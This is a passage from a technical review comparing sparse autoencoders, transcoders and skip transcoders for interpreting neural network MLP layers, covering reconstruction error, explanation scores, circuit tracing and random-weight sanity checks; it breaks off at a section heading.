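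The choice of settings may matter as much as any of these, since in each study the method that did better was the one the settings had been designed for. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a learning rate that worked for transcoders and applied it to SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues started from a recipe developed for SAEs and made two changes for transcoders. In their SAEs, each latent's encoder direction starts out equal to its decoder direction, which is a sensible first guess when input and target are the same vector. A transcoder's input and target are different vectors, so the team dropped this starting point and stopped subtracting the decoder's bias from the input. Both changes are reasonable, but the rest of the recipe stayed as it was for SAEs.

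### Gemma Scope 2 has the dictionaries but no comparison

The follow-up release of December 2025 could have settled the question for Google's models, because its SAEs and plain transcoders come in pairs with the same model, layer, width and target L0. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries on five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has plain transcoders, skip transcoders and SAEs on the MLP's output, each with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have versions with about 64,000 latents and target L0 values of 50 and 150.

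The technical paper does not directly compare plain transcoders with SAEs. It compares SAEs at different sites with each other, and transcoders with and without a skip connection. The skip connection lowers FVU at a given L0, so skip transcoders reconstruct better than plain ones. These comparisons don't show whether plain transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs, or whether adding the skip connection would make up any difference.

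### Equal or slightly better on an image model

The cleanest recent comparison comes from *DifFRACT*, which studies FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text prompts by removing noise in four steps. Each early layer of FLUX has one MLP for image positions and another for prompt tokens. *DifFRACT* uses both MLPs in layers 6, 12 and 18, which makes six configurations, and trains three SAEs and three transcoders for each.

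The transcoders and SAEs had the same training setup and architecture, with 49,152 latents, an L1 penalty and an extra input for the current denoising step. They differed only in what the encoder received, which was the MLP's input for transcoders and its output for SAEs. In all six configurations, the transcoders' error at matched L0 was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly lower.

Three of the six configurations use prompt vectors, and they provide less evidence about meaningful text than their number suggests. FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the prompt vectors used in training came from padding. At the default sparsity penalty, the layer 12 transcoder for the prompt left only 0.13% of the variance unexplained with 23 active latents, while the one for the image left 28.7% with 192. The comparison between transcoders and sparse autoencoders is still fair because both used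 the same vectors.

The SAEs were also trained with the recipe developed for the transcoders, so their settings may again have been less suitable. Because the dictionaries used an L1 penalty, the result doesn't test whether JumpReLU favours SAEs.

### Why not seeing the target may not matter

The transcoder's encoder never receives the MLP output $y$, but its input $x$ contains all the information needed to determine $y$, because the MLP computes $y$ from $x$ alone. The transcoder may still reconstruct $y$ less accurately than a sparse autoencoder does, because it has to imitate the MLP's computation with a single linear map followed by a sparsity rule.

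The SAE's encoder is just as simple, and its task isn't trivial either. Take any decoder and allow at most $k$ active latents. For each $y$ there is a best possible set of latent values,

$$z^*(y) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0,\ \lVert z\rVert_0 \le k} \lVert y - W_{\text{dec}}\,z - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of latents that aren't zero. No encoder can achieve a lower error with this decoder, whatever it reads. An SAE with an unlimited encoder could find $z^*(y)$ by searching. So could a transcoder with an unlimited encoder, by first computing $y$ from $x$, and the two would tie. Real encoders have one layer, so the ranking depends on whether one layer gets closer to $z^*$ from $y$ or from $x$.

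With gated neurons, the SAE has the advantage because $y$ already contains the product that the transcoder must approximate. The transcoder did better in *Sparse Transformer*, which studied a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of the model's MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute to the output for any token. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The normalized squared error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE.

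The transcoder has an advantage in this model because the MLP is itself a TopK transcoder. A transcoder that copied the MLP's weights would have no error. The SAE has to work out which 8 of 8,192 directions add up to a 256-dimensional vector. That many directions must overlap in 256 dimensions, which exposes the SAE's linear encoder to interference. The SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct as input, but that doesn't make up for this difficulty. The transcoder's latents also resembled the model's own neurons more closely than the SAE's did.

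An ordinary MLP has no exact solution with 8 active latents, so a fourfold advantage is unlikely elsewhere. Still, the experiment refutes the general claim that a transcoder must do worse because it doesn't receive its target as input. It also slightly weakens the JumpReLU explanation, because TopK, like JumpReLU, avoids the shrinkage of an L1 penalty, and the transcoder still reconstructed better here.

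### What the disagreement supports

| Comparison | Model | Sparsity rule | Score at matched L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT2-small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | L1 | model's loss | transcoders equal or better |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | loss increase | transcoders worse |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | L1 | squared error | transcoders equal or modestly better |
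| *Sparse Transformer* | small model with sparse MLPs | TopK | squared error | transcoder better |

Transcoders lost only one of the four comparisons. That comparison used a different model and a different sparsity rule from the other three, so these results can't show which of the two was responsible. The studies also used different metrics. The 2024 studies measured damage to the model's predictions, while the 2026 studies measured squared error, which measures reconstruction in the strict sense.

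In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and passed the MLP's reduced output through a learned linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, even though the FVU was substantially higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they trained their linear map partly on KL divergence, while McDougall and colleagues trained most of the Gemma 3 transcoders on squared error alone. Still, the experiment shows that a lower squared error doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are better preserved, so the good squared errors on FLUX can't outweigh the bad losses on Gemma 2.

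Together, the 2024 results show that the ranking can change with the model and the training recipe, but they aren't good estimates of the gap between well-trained dictionaries today. The GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries were trained on few tokens, with an L1 penalty and no protection against dead latents, and researchers have since improved that recipe. The Gemma 2 result comes from one suite for one model, and Lieberum and colleagues couldn't rule out a coding error.

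There is no good evidence that plain transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs worse in general, and some evidence that they can match or beat SAEs. The question is still open for current language models. Paulo and colleagues' study of Pythia, Llama and Gemma models is also relevant, though it is mainly about how well the latents can be explained. A more decisive test would measure both FVU and loss increase for each of the matched pairs in Gemma Scope 2. It would also need new dictionaries with the learning rate tuned separately for each method, because the existing pairs share most of their training settings.

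## Do transcoders get better explanations, and what does the skip connection change?

Transcoders scored clearly better than SAEs on explanations in the main study comparing them directly, and adding a skip connection removed the plain transcoder's disadvantage in loss. The skip connection's effect on interpretability is less clear, because explanation scores measure only latents and the connection has none.

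Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of models from the Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, along with transcoders that predict the same outputs. They used 8 billion training tokens, over a hundred times as many as in the first GPT-2 and Pythia comparison, and TopK with $k$ between 32 and 128, so dictionaries with the same $k$ match in L0. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions for about 500 latents from each dictionary and also did the scoring. These are the results for Pythia-160M at $k = 32$:

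| Dictionary | Fuzzing score | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's output | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder trades a slightly worse loss for much better explanations. The skip transcoder does better than the SAE on both.

The SAE and the transcoder differ by 10.8 points in fuzzing score, which is far too large a gap to be chance. With 500 latents per dictionary, and assuming scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of a difference between two dictionaries is about 1 point. The two kinds of transcoder differ by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The skip connection's clear benefit is a smaller increase in loss, about 40% less than the plain transcoder's.

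Paulo and colleagues report plain transcoders only for Pythia-160M, so we can't tell how much of a skip transcoder's result on the larger Llama and Gemma models depends on the skip connection. The loss increases for Llama and Gemma also move in steps of about half a percentage point, as if they had been rounded. Rounding that coarse could hide or create a difference as small as the 0.37 points between the SAE and the skip transcoder on Pythia-160M.

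### What a good score still allows

A small percentage increase in loss can mean a substantial drop in ability. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP in Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder with $k = 32$ and 32,768 latents. The model's loss rose to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data.

Paulo and Belrose then tested whether the written descriptions could replace the encoder. They gave Llama 3 8B a latent's description and some text, and it predicted how active the latent was on the last token. They rescaled the predictions so that each latent would be active about as often as it really was, and passed them to the transcoder's decoder. When every latent was predicted, the loss was about as high as with the MLP's output set to zero. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

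The main problem was false positives. On average, the predictions identified only about 80% of inactive latents as inactive. With 32,768 latents, that makes more than 6,500 false activations per token before any rescaling, compared with 32 real ones. A description can therefore get a high fuzzing score and still be much too imprecise to replace the latent. The transcoder's better score shows that its latents are easier to describe, but not that the descriptions capture most of what the latents do.

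### The appendix is less favourable

The per-layer results in Paulo and colleagues' appendix are more mixed than the results in the main table. In layers 2 to 10 of Pythia-160M, plain transcoders explain 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less of the variance than SAEs do. This small difference is consistent with the transcoders' slightly higher loss.

On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs score better on sparse probing at all three layers where the appendix reports both methods. A dictionary's latents can therefore be easier to describe but less useful for finding concepts chosen in advance. The absorption results are noisy and favour neither method consistently.

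The probing result may not hold in general. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single units could identify the topic of a news article. The paper's own method was competitive with transcoders and better than TopK SAEs, which suggests that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on that task. But the study used different models and far fewer training tokens, so it can't overturn the Gemma result.

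### Weak points in the comparison

The Gemma SAEs are a poor baseline because they explain only 16% to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output. Beating their explanation scores is less impressive than beating those of a well-trained SAE.

Dead latents may be part of the reason. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who studied circuit tracing in 2025, found that TopK tends to leave many latents dead unless an extra loss term prevents it. Paulo and colleagues trained without such a term. Dead latents could also affect the explanation scores. TopK activates 32 of the 32,768 latents on each token, so the average latent is active on one token in 1,024. If half of them are dead, the rest must be active twice as often on average. In SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that latents with higher activation frequencies were slightly harder to explain. If more latents died in the SAEs than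 in the transcoders, the SAEs would therefore score lower for a reason that better training could fix.

Oddly, the plain transcoder's loss increase on Pythia-160M rises from 1.23% to 1.46% when $k$ doubles from 32 to 64, although more active latents should let it match the MLP at least as well. Perhaps that training run went badly, or perhaps the squared error fell while the damage to the predictions grew, since training minimised only the squared error. This unexplained change of 0.23 points makes it hard to draw conclusions from the 0.13-point difference between the SAE and the transcoder at $k = 32$. The skip transcoder's 0.50-point advantage over the plain one is more reliable, but still uncertain. Repeated training runs would help. *Sparse Transformer* trained its dictionaries with three random seeds at several values of $k$ and with two other sparsity rules, and the transcoder was better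 than the SAE in every configuration. However, that model was designed to have sparse MLPs, so we can't assume the result holds for Pythia.

The explanation scores are also confounded by a difference in what the encoders read. The SAE's encoder reads the MLP's output, while the transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, which contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Concepts may be easier to recognise in the input. In the blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, where both encoders read the MLP's input, the transcoder's advantage was much smaller. That test was too small and too different to determine how much of the 10.8 points comes from the choice of input. Scoring an SAE on the MLP's input with the same pipeline would measure this.

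Paulo and Belrose (2025) later argued in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that scores from this kind of pipeline make it difficult to separate the quality of a latent from the quality of its description and of the scoring.

### What the skip path computes

The skip path, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, is a matrix multiplication computed in full on every token. It has no latents, threshold or sparsity penalty. In the implementation Paulo and Belrose describe, both $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero, and during training the squared error alone determines how much each contributes to the output.

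The skip matrix is small compared with the whole dictionary, but it uses more weights on each token than the active latents use in the decoder. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a transcoder with 24,576 latents had 37.7 million parameters, and the skip connection added about 0.6 million. Nearly all of the latents are inactive on any one token. With $k = 32$ and vectors of 768 numbers, the active latents use 32 × 768 = 24,576 decoder weights, while the skip path uses all 768 × 768 = 589,824 of its weights, 24 times as many.

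The matrix gets around the plain transcoder's limit on rank, but only in part. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a skip transcoder with a set $A$ of active latents, it is

$$J(x) = W_{\text{skip}} + W_{\text{dec}}^{A}\,W_{\text{enc}}^{A},$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{A}$ and $W_{\text{enc}}^{A}$ contain only the weights of the active latents. The first term can have full rank, so the output can respond to changes in every direction of the input. But the first term is the same for every token. If one subtracts the Jacobian at one token from the Jacobian at another, $W_{\text{skip}}$ cancels out, and the rank of what remains is at most $2k$. With $k = 32$, that is 64 out of a possible 768. The skip path thus supplies a detailed response that never changes, while everything that depends on context is still limited by the number of active latents.

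Results from two other designs suggest that this remaining limit matters. Oldfield and colleagues propose a mixture of decoders, which gives each sparse unit its own matrix instead of a single direction. On four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it increased the model's loss less than plain or skip transcoders did at every level of sparsity, with slightly fewer parameters than the skip transcoders. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tried a similar design on one layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. At a given L0, their smallest versions had lower squared error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

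These designs reconstruct better partly because an active unit can do much more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the conditions that activate a unit are about as interpretable as those for a transcoder latent, but that what the unit's matrix does is harder to interpret. The skip path has a simpler form of the same problem, since it has only one matrix, which is always active.

### Do the latents improve, or does the matrix do their work?

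Paulo and colleagues see the skip connection as a way to free the latents from copying a linear map. Latents are badly suited to this because a transcoder that copies a linear response along a direction $v$ needs one latent for positive values of $v\cdot x$ and another for negative values. If $v\cdot x$ is rarely near zero, one of the two is active on almost every token. With only 32 active latents per token, a few such pairs would take up a large share of them. McDougall and colleagues similarly argue that the skip path models the linear part of an MLP more faithfully and leaves the decoder to represent structure that is new or nonlinear.

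The less favourable reading is that the skip matrix takes over part of the MLP's computation, which the latents' explanations then don't cover. A fuzzing score depends on when latents are active, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ isn't a latent, so it could contribute 5% of the reconstruction or 80% without directly changing the score. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) accurately describes the skip connection as improving reconstruction "at no cost to interpretability scores", but those scores could stay the same even if we understood less of what the MLP does.

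The absolute-value network shows how much of the computation a list of active latents can leave out. The skip transcoder computes $|x|$ as $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, using one latent where the plain transcoder needs two. Every latent has a perfect description ("active when the input is positive" or "active when the input is negative"), so both dictionaries could get a perfect explanation score. But when $x = -0.7$, the skip transcoder has no active latent. The skip path produces the whole output of 0.7, so a list of active latents would explain none of it.

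This example also shows that the skip path needn't represent the linear part of the MLP in the ordinary sense. Over inputs between −1 and 1, the best affine approximation to $|x|$ is the constant 0.5, because the falling and rising halves cancel out. Yet the skip path has a weight of −1. Training can use the skip matrix so that the transcoder needs one fewer latent, even when the function has no linear trend to copy.

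In a language model, the missing latent might be one that a researcher was looking for. Suppose an MLP always reduces the "French text" direction in the residual stream by 30%. A plain transcoder has to use a latent for French to reproduce this. A skip transcoder can reproduce the reduction with its skip matrix and have no latent for French, with the same output and perhaps the same average explanation score. Sparse probing would reveal the difference. If this happened often, it could explain the skip transcoders' weaker probing scores on Gemma 2 2B. But without plain transcoders for comparison, the encoders' different inputs could equally be the cause.

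The available explanation scores don't give much support to the idea that the skip connection frees latents either. Latents that copy a linear map should be active often and hard to describe, so removing them should raise the average score, but it rose by only 1 point on Pythia-160M. An unweighted average might miss the improvement, though. If 90% of a dictionary's latents were active on one token in 10,000 and scored 90%, while the other 10% were active on one token in 100 and scored 60%, the unweighted average would be 87%. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would give 62%, because the frequent latents account for most of the activity. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports fuzzing scores averaged both ways for its own dictionaries. A weighted comparison of plain and skip transcoders would be a better test of Paulo and colleagues' view.

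### A control that would separate the two readings

The simplest baseline is an affine map with no latents at all. Paulo and colleagues propose an affine control too, and the least-squares solution is easy to write down:

$$W_{\text{aff}} = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, x)^{-1}, \qquad b_{\text{aff}} = \mathbb E[y] - W_{\text{aff}}\,\mathbb E[x].$$

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to calculate this map directly from an MLP's weights if its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. For a language model, whose activations may not be Gaussian, one can instead estimate the covariances from recorded inputs and outputs.

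The error of this map alone shows how much of the MLP's output a dictionary can reproduce without finding any features, but not whether the skip connection improves the latents. Testing that requires freezing the latents and decoder of a trained plain transcoder, then fitting the best affine map from $x$ to its remaining error. This gives the plain transcoder a skip path without letting its latents adapt to it. The result can then be compared with a skip transcoder of the same size and $k$, trained in the usual way.

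Suppose the FVU is 0.30 for the plain transcoder, 0.22 once it has the added map, and 0.20 for the skip transcoder. Then 0.08 of the 0.10 improvement comes from adding the map without changing the latents, and only 0.02 comes from joint training. If the added map instead lowered the FVU only to 0.29, nearly all of the improvement would depend on training the latents and the map together, as Paulo and colleagues' view predicts. Even then, one would have to check the latents, because joint training can also reduce the number of latents needed, as it does for $|x|$.

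Deleting the skip path from a finished skip transcoder would be a worse test. In the absolute-value example, the remaining latent would predict $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose squared error is four times the variance of the target. The latent would therefore score worse than simply predicting the target's mean, even though it reproduces the target exactly when combined with the skip path.

A fair comparison would also give the SAE an affine path. On Pythia-160M, the transcoder had a lower loss than the SAE only after it gained the skip connection, which the SAE didn't have. An SAE could still compute its latents from $y$ while an added matrix maps the MLP's input to part of the reconstruction. If such an SAE had a lower loss than the skip transcoder, the affine path would explain the table's loss result, and transcoders would keep only their advantage in explanations.

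An affine map is simple. It responds to each input direction in the same way on every token, and linear algebra can rank the directions it uses most. Belrose and Rigg ranked the directions in an affine approximation of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing the top four from the images brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten made it nearly random, though people could still read the digits. It may therefore be possible to explain a skip path without using latents. But the experiment also shows that a network can depend heavily on what an affine map represents, which is a reason to examine the skip path before treating it as background.

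### Better reconstruction didn't reliably improve circuits

Paulo and colleagues didn't test skip transcoders on circuits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (including Paulo and Shabalin) later did. They trained sets of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens, with and without skip connections, and traced circuits for 260 prompts. The skip connection lowered the reconstruction error at the same sparsity, as before. But it also generally lowered the replacement score, except when very few latents were active. This score is the share of influence on the model's output that traces back to input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors.

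They attribute this to how the two scores treat the skip path. The input to a later layer contains errors from the transcoders at earlier layers, and the skip path passes these errors on. Squared error counts the skip path's entire contribution as part of the transcoder's reconstruction. The replacement score counts only the part that came from earlier latents as explained, and treats the part that came from earlier errors as unexplained. A skip matrix can therefore help to reproduce an MLP's output while making that output harder to attribute to anything in the graph.

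The result was better for skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B. They again had lower replacement scores at the same squared error, but they reduced squared error enough to perform better overall. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still don't consider skip transcoders a clear improvement for circuit tracing.

McDougall and colleagues report a more favourable result from Gemma 3 1B. On one prompt, in which the model had to complete an abbreviation, the graphs with skip connections needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This held for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. A single prompt is little evidence, and a smaller graph is ambiguous. The skip connection may have removed latents that only copied, or its matrix may have absorbed steps that a reader would want to see.

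## Do higher explanation scores show that the features are the network's own?

Transcoders lead SAEs in explanation scores, so language models can describe their latents more accurately. Saying that the network itself computes with the properties they describe is a stronger claim. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the upper end require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes, which explanation scoring doesn't involve. A high score could still be good indirect evidence if dictionaries that had learned little about a network reliably scored badly.

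### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training SAEs with some weights held at or near their random starting values. Most of its results come from SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The results below are for SAEs with an L0 of 160 that use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token.

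| SAE | Held random | Free to learn | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | everything | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions, within a cosine of 0.8 | encoder, and limited turns of the decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | encoder | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | activation thresholds and decoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |

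The causal editing test replaces some of the latent values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A dictionary scores well if the model then changes its answer about the chosen attribute (e.g. the country) but not about the others.

To compute explanation scores, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then judged 50 passages where it was active and 50 where it wasn't. In their headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The soft-frozen BatchTopK version scored 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

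In the soft-frozen experiment, the encoder was free to learn. An explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The result therefore shows that a latent can be active in a pattern that is easy to describe while its decoder direction stays close to a random vector, but not that an untrained dictionary would score 0.87.

The decoder directions are also less random than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. Suppose $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is the direction of a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows

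$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

and this $w$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out exact alignment with the feature, but not the partial alignment in this example.

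They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the largest possible cosine with $f$ to about 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So editing scores depend little on how far the decoder can move, at least in this range.

The frozen encoder tests explanation scores more directly, since each latent's direction is random and training sets only its threshold. Scores fall sharply, which shows that they reflect some of what an encoder learns. But a scoring model that guessed would almost never get more than 70 of 100 passages right, so the 30% of latents above 0.7 have patterns that a description can capture. Perhaps the passages furthest along a random direction tend to resemble each other. Whatever the reason, a good description of one latent is weak evidence that training found its direction.

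Ordinary training may also leave many directions close to where they started. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training steps, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs reconstruct well largely by making small adjustments to random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

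They also tested recovery on artificial data, where the true directions are known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had matching size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true directions and the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the directions and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK's advantage is relevant because the main comparison of SAEs with transcoders used TopK. On real activations, however, TopK SAEs with frozen parts were competitive with fully trained ones.

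Korznikov and colleagues didn't run these controls on transcoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same. A frozen-encoder test would be especially useful for transcoders, because their encoders read the MLP's input, while the encoders of the SAEs they are compared with read its output. If random directions in the input scored 10 points higher than random directions in the output, that difference could account for the transcoders' entire lead.

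### How large a difference is reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measures the noise in the SAEBench scores. Its author, David Chanin, ran the explanation test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new random seed and 1,000 latents each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two dictionaries are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt 2$ times as large. Allowing for the small number of runs, two single scores have to differ by

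$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

The transcoders' lead of 10.8 points (0.108) came from a different pipeline, but it is almost seven times this threshold. The difference of 0.02 to 0.03 between fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs is much less certain. When Chanin used only 200 latents, as Korznikov and colleagues did, repeated scores for the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.010, so a difference of 0.02 between two such runs could easily be due to chance.

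Repeating the evaluation doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably. Four measured reconstruction, two probing and one causal editing, and none was an explanation score. Explanation scores can detect a large difference, such as the one between an SAE and a transcoder. But researchers usually compare small changes to one design, and which variant scores higher may then depend on the seed.

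A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, which made the reconstruction meaningless. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the score for causal editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

Shuffling the decoder would also leave a transcoder's explanation score unchanged. Ignoring the decoder matters more for a transcoder, because a transcoder is useful for how each latent connects something in the MLP's input to something in its output. The 10.8-point lead depends only on the input side of that connection, so it would be just as large if every latent wrote the wrong output.

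Chanin also built a dictionary with random weights and the same L0, and it scored 0.694. That score doesn't show that its latents were nearly as understandable as the trained ones, because a scoring model that never predicts activity gets about 0.71 on the SAEBench mix of passages. The frozen-encoder result is better evidence that random directions can have describable patterns, because its test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

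### Frequent latents can change the result

An average score also depends on how much weight each latent gets. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* shows how much this can matter, using skip transcoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1. TopK chooses the active latents as usual, and each is then set to 1.

Many latents fit their descriptions only when they are strongly active. One latent in an ordinary skip transcoder responded to documentation inside Python code at most strengths, but its weakest activations were in all kinds of text. Giving every activation the same strength is meant to prevent this, because a latent then has no weak activations that could have a second meaning.

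On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the binary versions matched or beat the ordinary ones at every layer and sparsity level when each latent counted equally, but often did worse when latents were weighted by how often they were active. Binary training produced some extremely frequent latents that were hard to describe. In one layer, the most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. The paper suggests that information once carried by weak activations moved into these latents.

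The reversal doesn't always happen. In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version won either way. These are its fuzzing scores, measured as F1, which combines how many of the scorer's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

| Skip transcoder | Each latent counts equally | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.779 | 0.658 |
| Binary | 0.880 | 0.801 |

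Weighting lowered the ordinary skip transcoder's score by 12 points, slightly more than the transcoders' lead over SAEs in unweighted average accuracy. The two measures differ, but the lead could shrink or grow considerably if one method had more latents that are both frequent and hard to describe.

Calculating a weighted average from a random sample is also risky. The study scored 100 latents per layer. If 10 latents out of 30,000 were active on half of all tokens, a sample of 100 would include one of them only about 3% of the time, and the average would jump when it did. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they are active would be safer.

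An explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about when a latent is active. One binary latent, described as responding to the verb "search" and its variants, scored perfectly on both detection and fuzzing, yet it was inactive on several uses of the word. The scores didn't reflect this because the inactive passages in the test were chosen at random and rarely mentioned searching. Inactive passages chosen to resemble the active ones would have made the test harder.

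The same study sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total activity, and removed one group at a time. Each removal raised the model's loss by nearly the same amount, except for two groups near the top of the range. For most of the range, then, how well a description predicts a latent is only weakly related to how much the model's predictions depend on that latent.

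### A language model with known units

Chanin could check some scores against artificial data with known features, but not explanation scores, which need real text. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by using its five-layer language model, which has sparse MLPs and processes real text (children's stories). At most 8 neurons per MLP are active on each token, so every MLP output is a sum of up to 8 known vectors.

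These neurons are also easy to understand. Their explanation score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for those of one with equally wide MLPs. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons can also account for individual predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

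Neurons in the ordinary models are as much a part of the computation as those in the sparse model, yet many of them scored little better than guessing. A unit can therefore belong to the network and still be hard to describe. An explanation score, high or low, doesn't show whether a unit is real or an artefact.

The test of dictionaries used the MLP at layer 2. The SAE and the transcoder had one latent for each of its 8,192 neurons and a matching L0, so either could in principle have learned exactly the right set of output directions. For each neuron's output vector $v_i$, the study found the most similar decoder direction $d_j$ in the dictionary and averaged the results:

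$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, d_j).$$

The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because with so many directions, one usually points roughly the right way. The transcoder's average is about twice as far above chance as the SAE's.

Neither dictionary came close to a perfect match. An average of 0.709 might mean that every neuron has a moderately similar latent, or that about 60% have an exact copy and the rest match no better than chance. The second case would be much better for reading a dictionary as a list of the network's units, provided one could tell which latents were the copies.

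The transcoder matched the neurons better in every configuration, not just the main one:

| Rule and number active | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

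The transcoder with 4 active latents and the SAE with 16 reconstruct the same activations about equally well, with errors of 0.024 and 0.025, but the transcoder matches the neurons more closely, with a cosine of 0.661 compared with 0.469. Its closer match is therefore not just a side effect of better reconstruction.

The MLP's resemblance to a TopK transcoder could also explain this result. *Sparse Transformer* argues that the setup also suits the SAE, because every output is a sparse sum of directions from a fixed set, as SAEs assume. It also reports that transcoders with 4 or 16 active latents, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, still match the neurons at least 1.5 times as closely as the SAEs do, even though they differ in form from the MLP.

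This answers only part of the objection, because changing how many latents are active doesn't change what each latent can compute. In all five configurations, a transcoder latent takes one weighted sum of the input and writes to the output along one direction, as a neuron in this model does. A stronger test would be to repeat the comparison on a sparse model with gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums.

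The comparison also uses a small, five-layer model of children's stories. Its neurons mostly represent wording, simple events and characters' states, and it has no abstract reasoning or detailed world knowledge for a dictionary to recover. The comparison doesn't include explanation scores for the two dictionaries, so it can't show whether the latents with the best descriptions are the ones that match neurons. It is still better evidence for transcoders than their explanation scores are, because it directly measures how well they recover the network's units.

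### Many transcoder latents match single neurons

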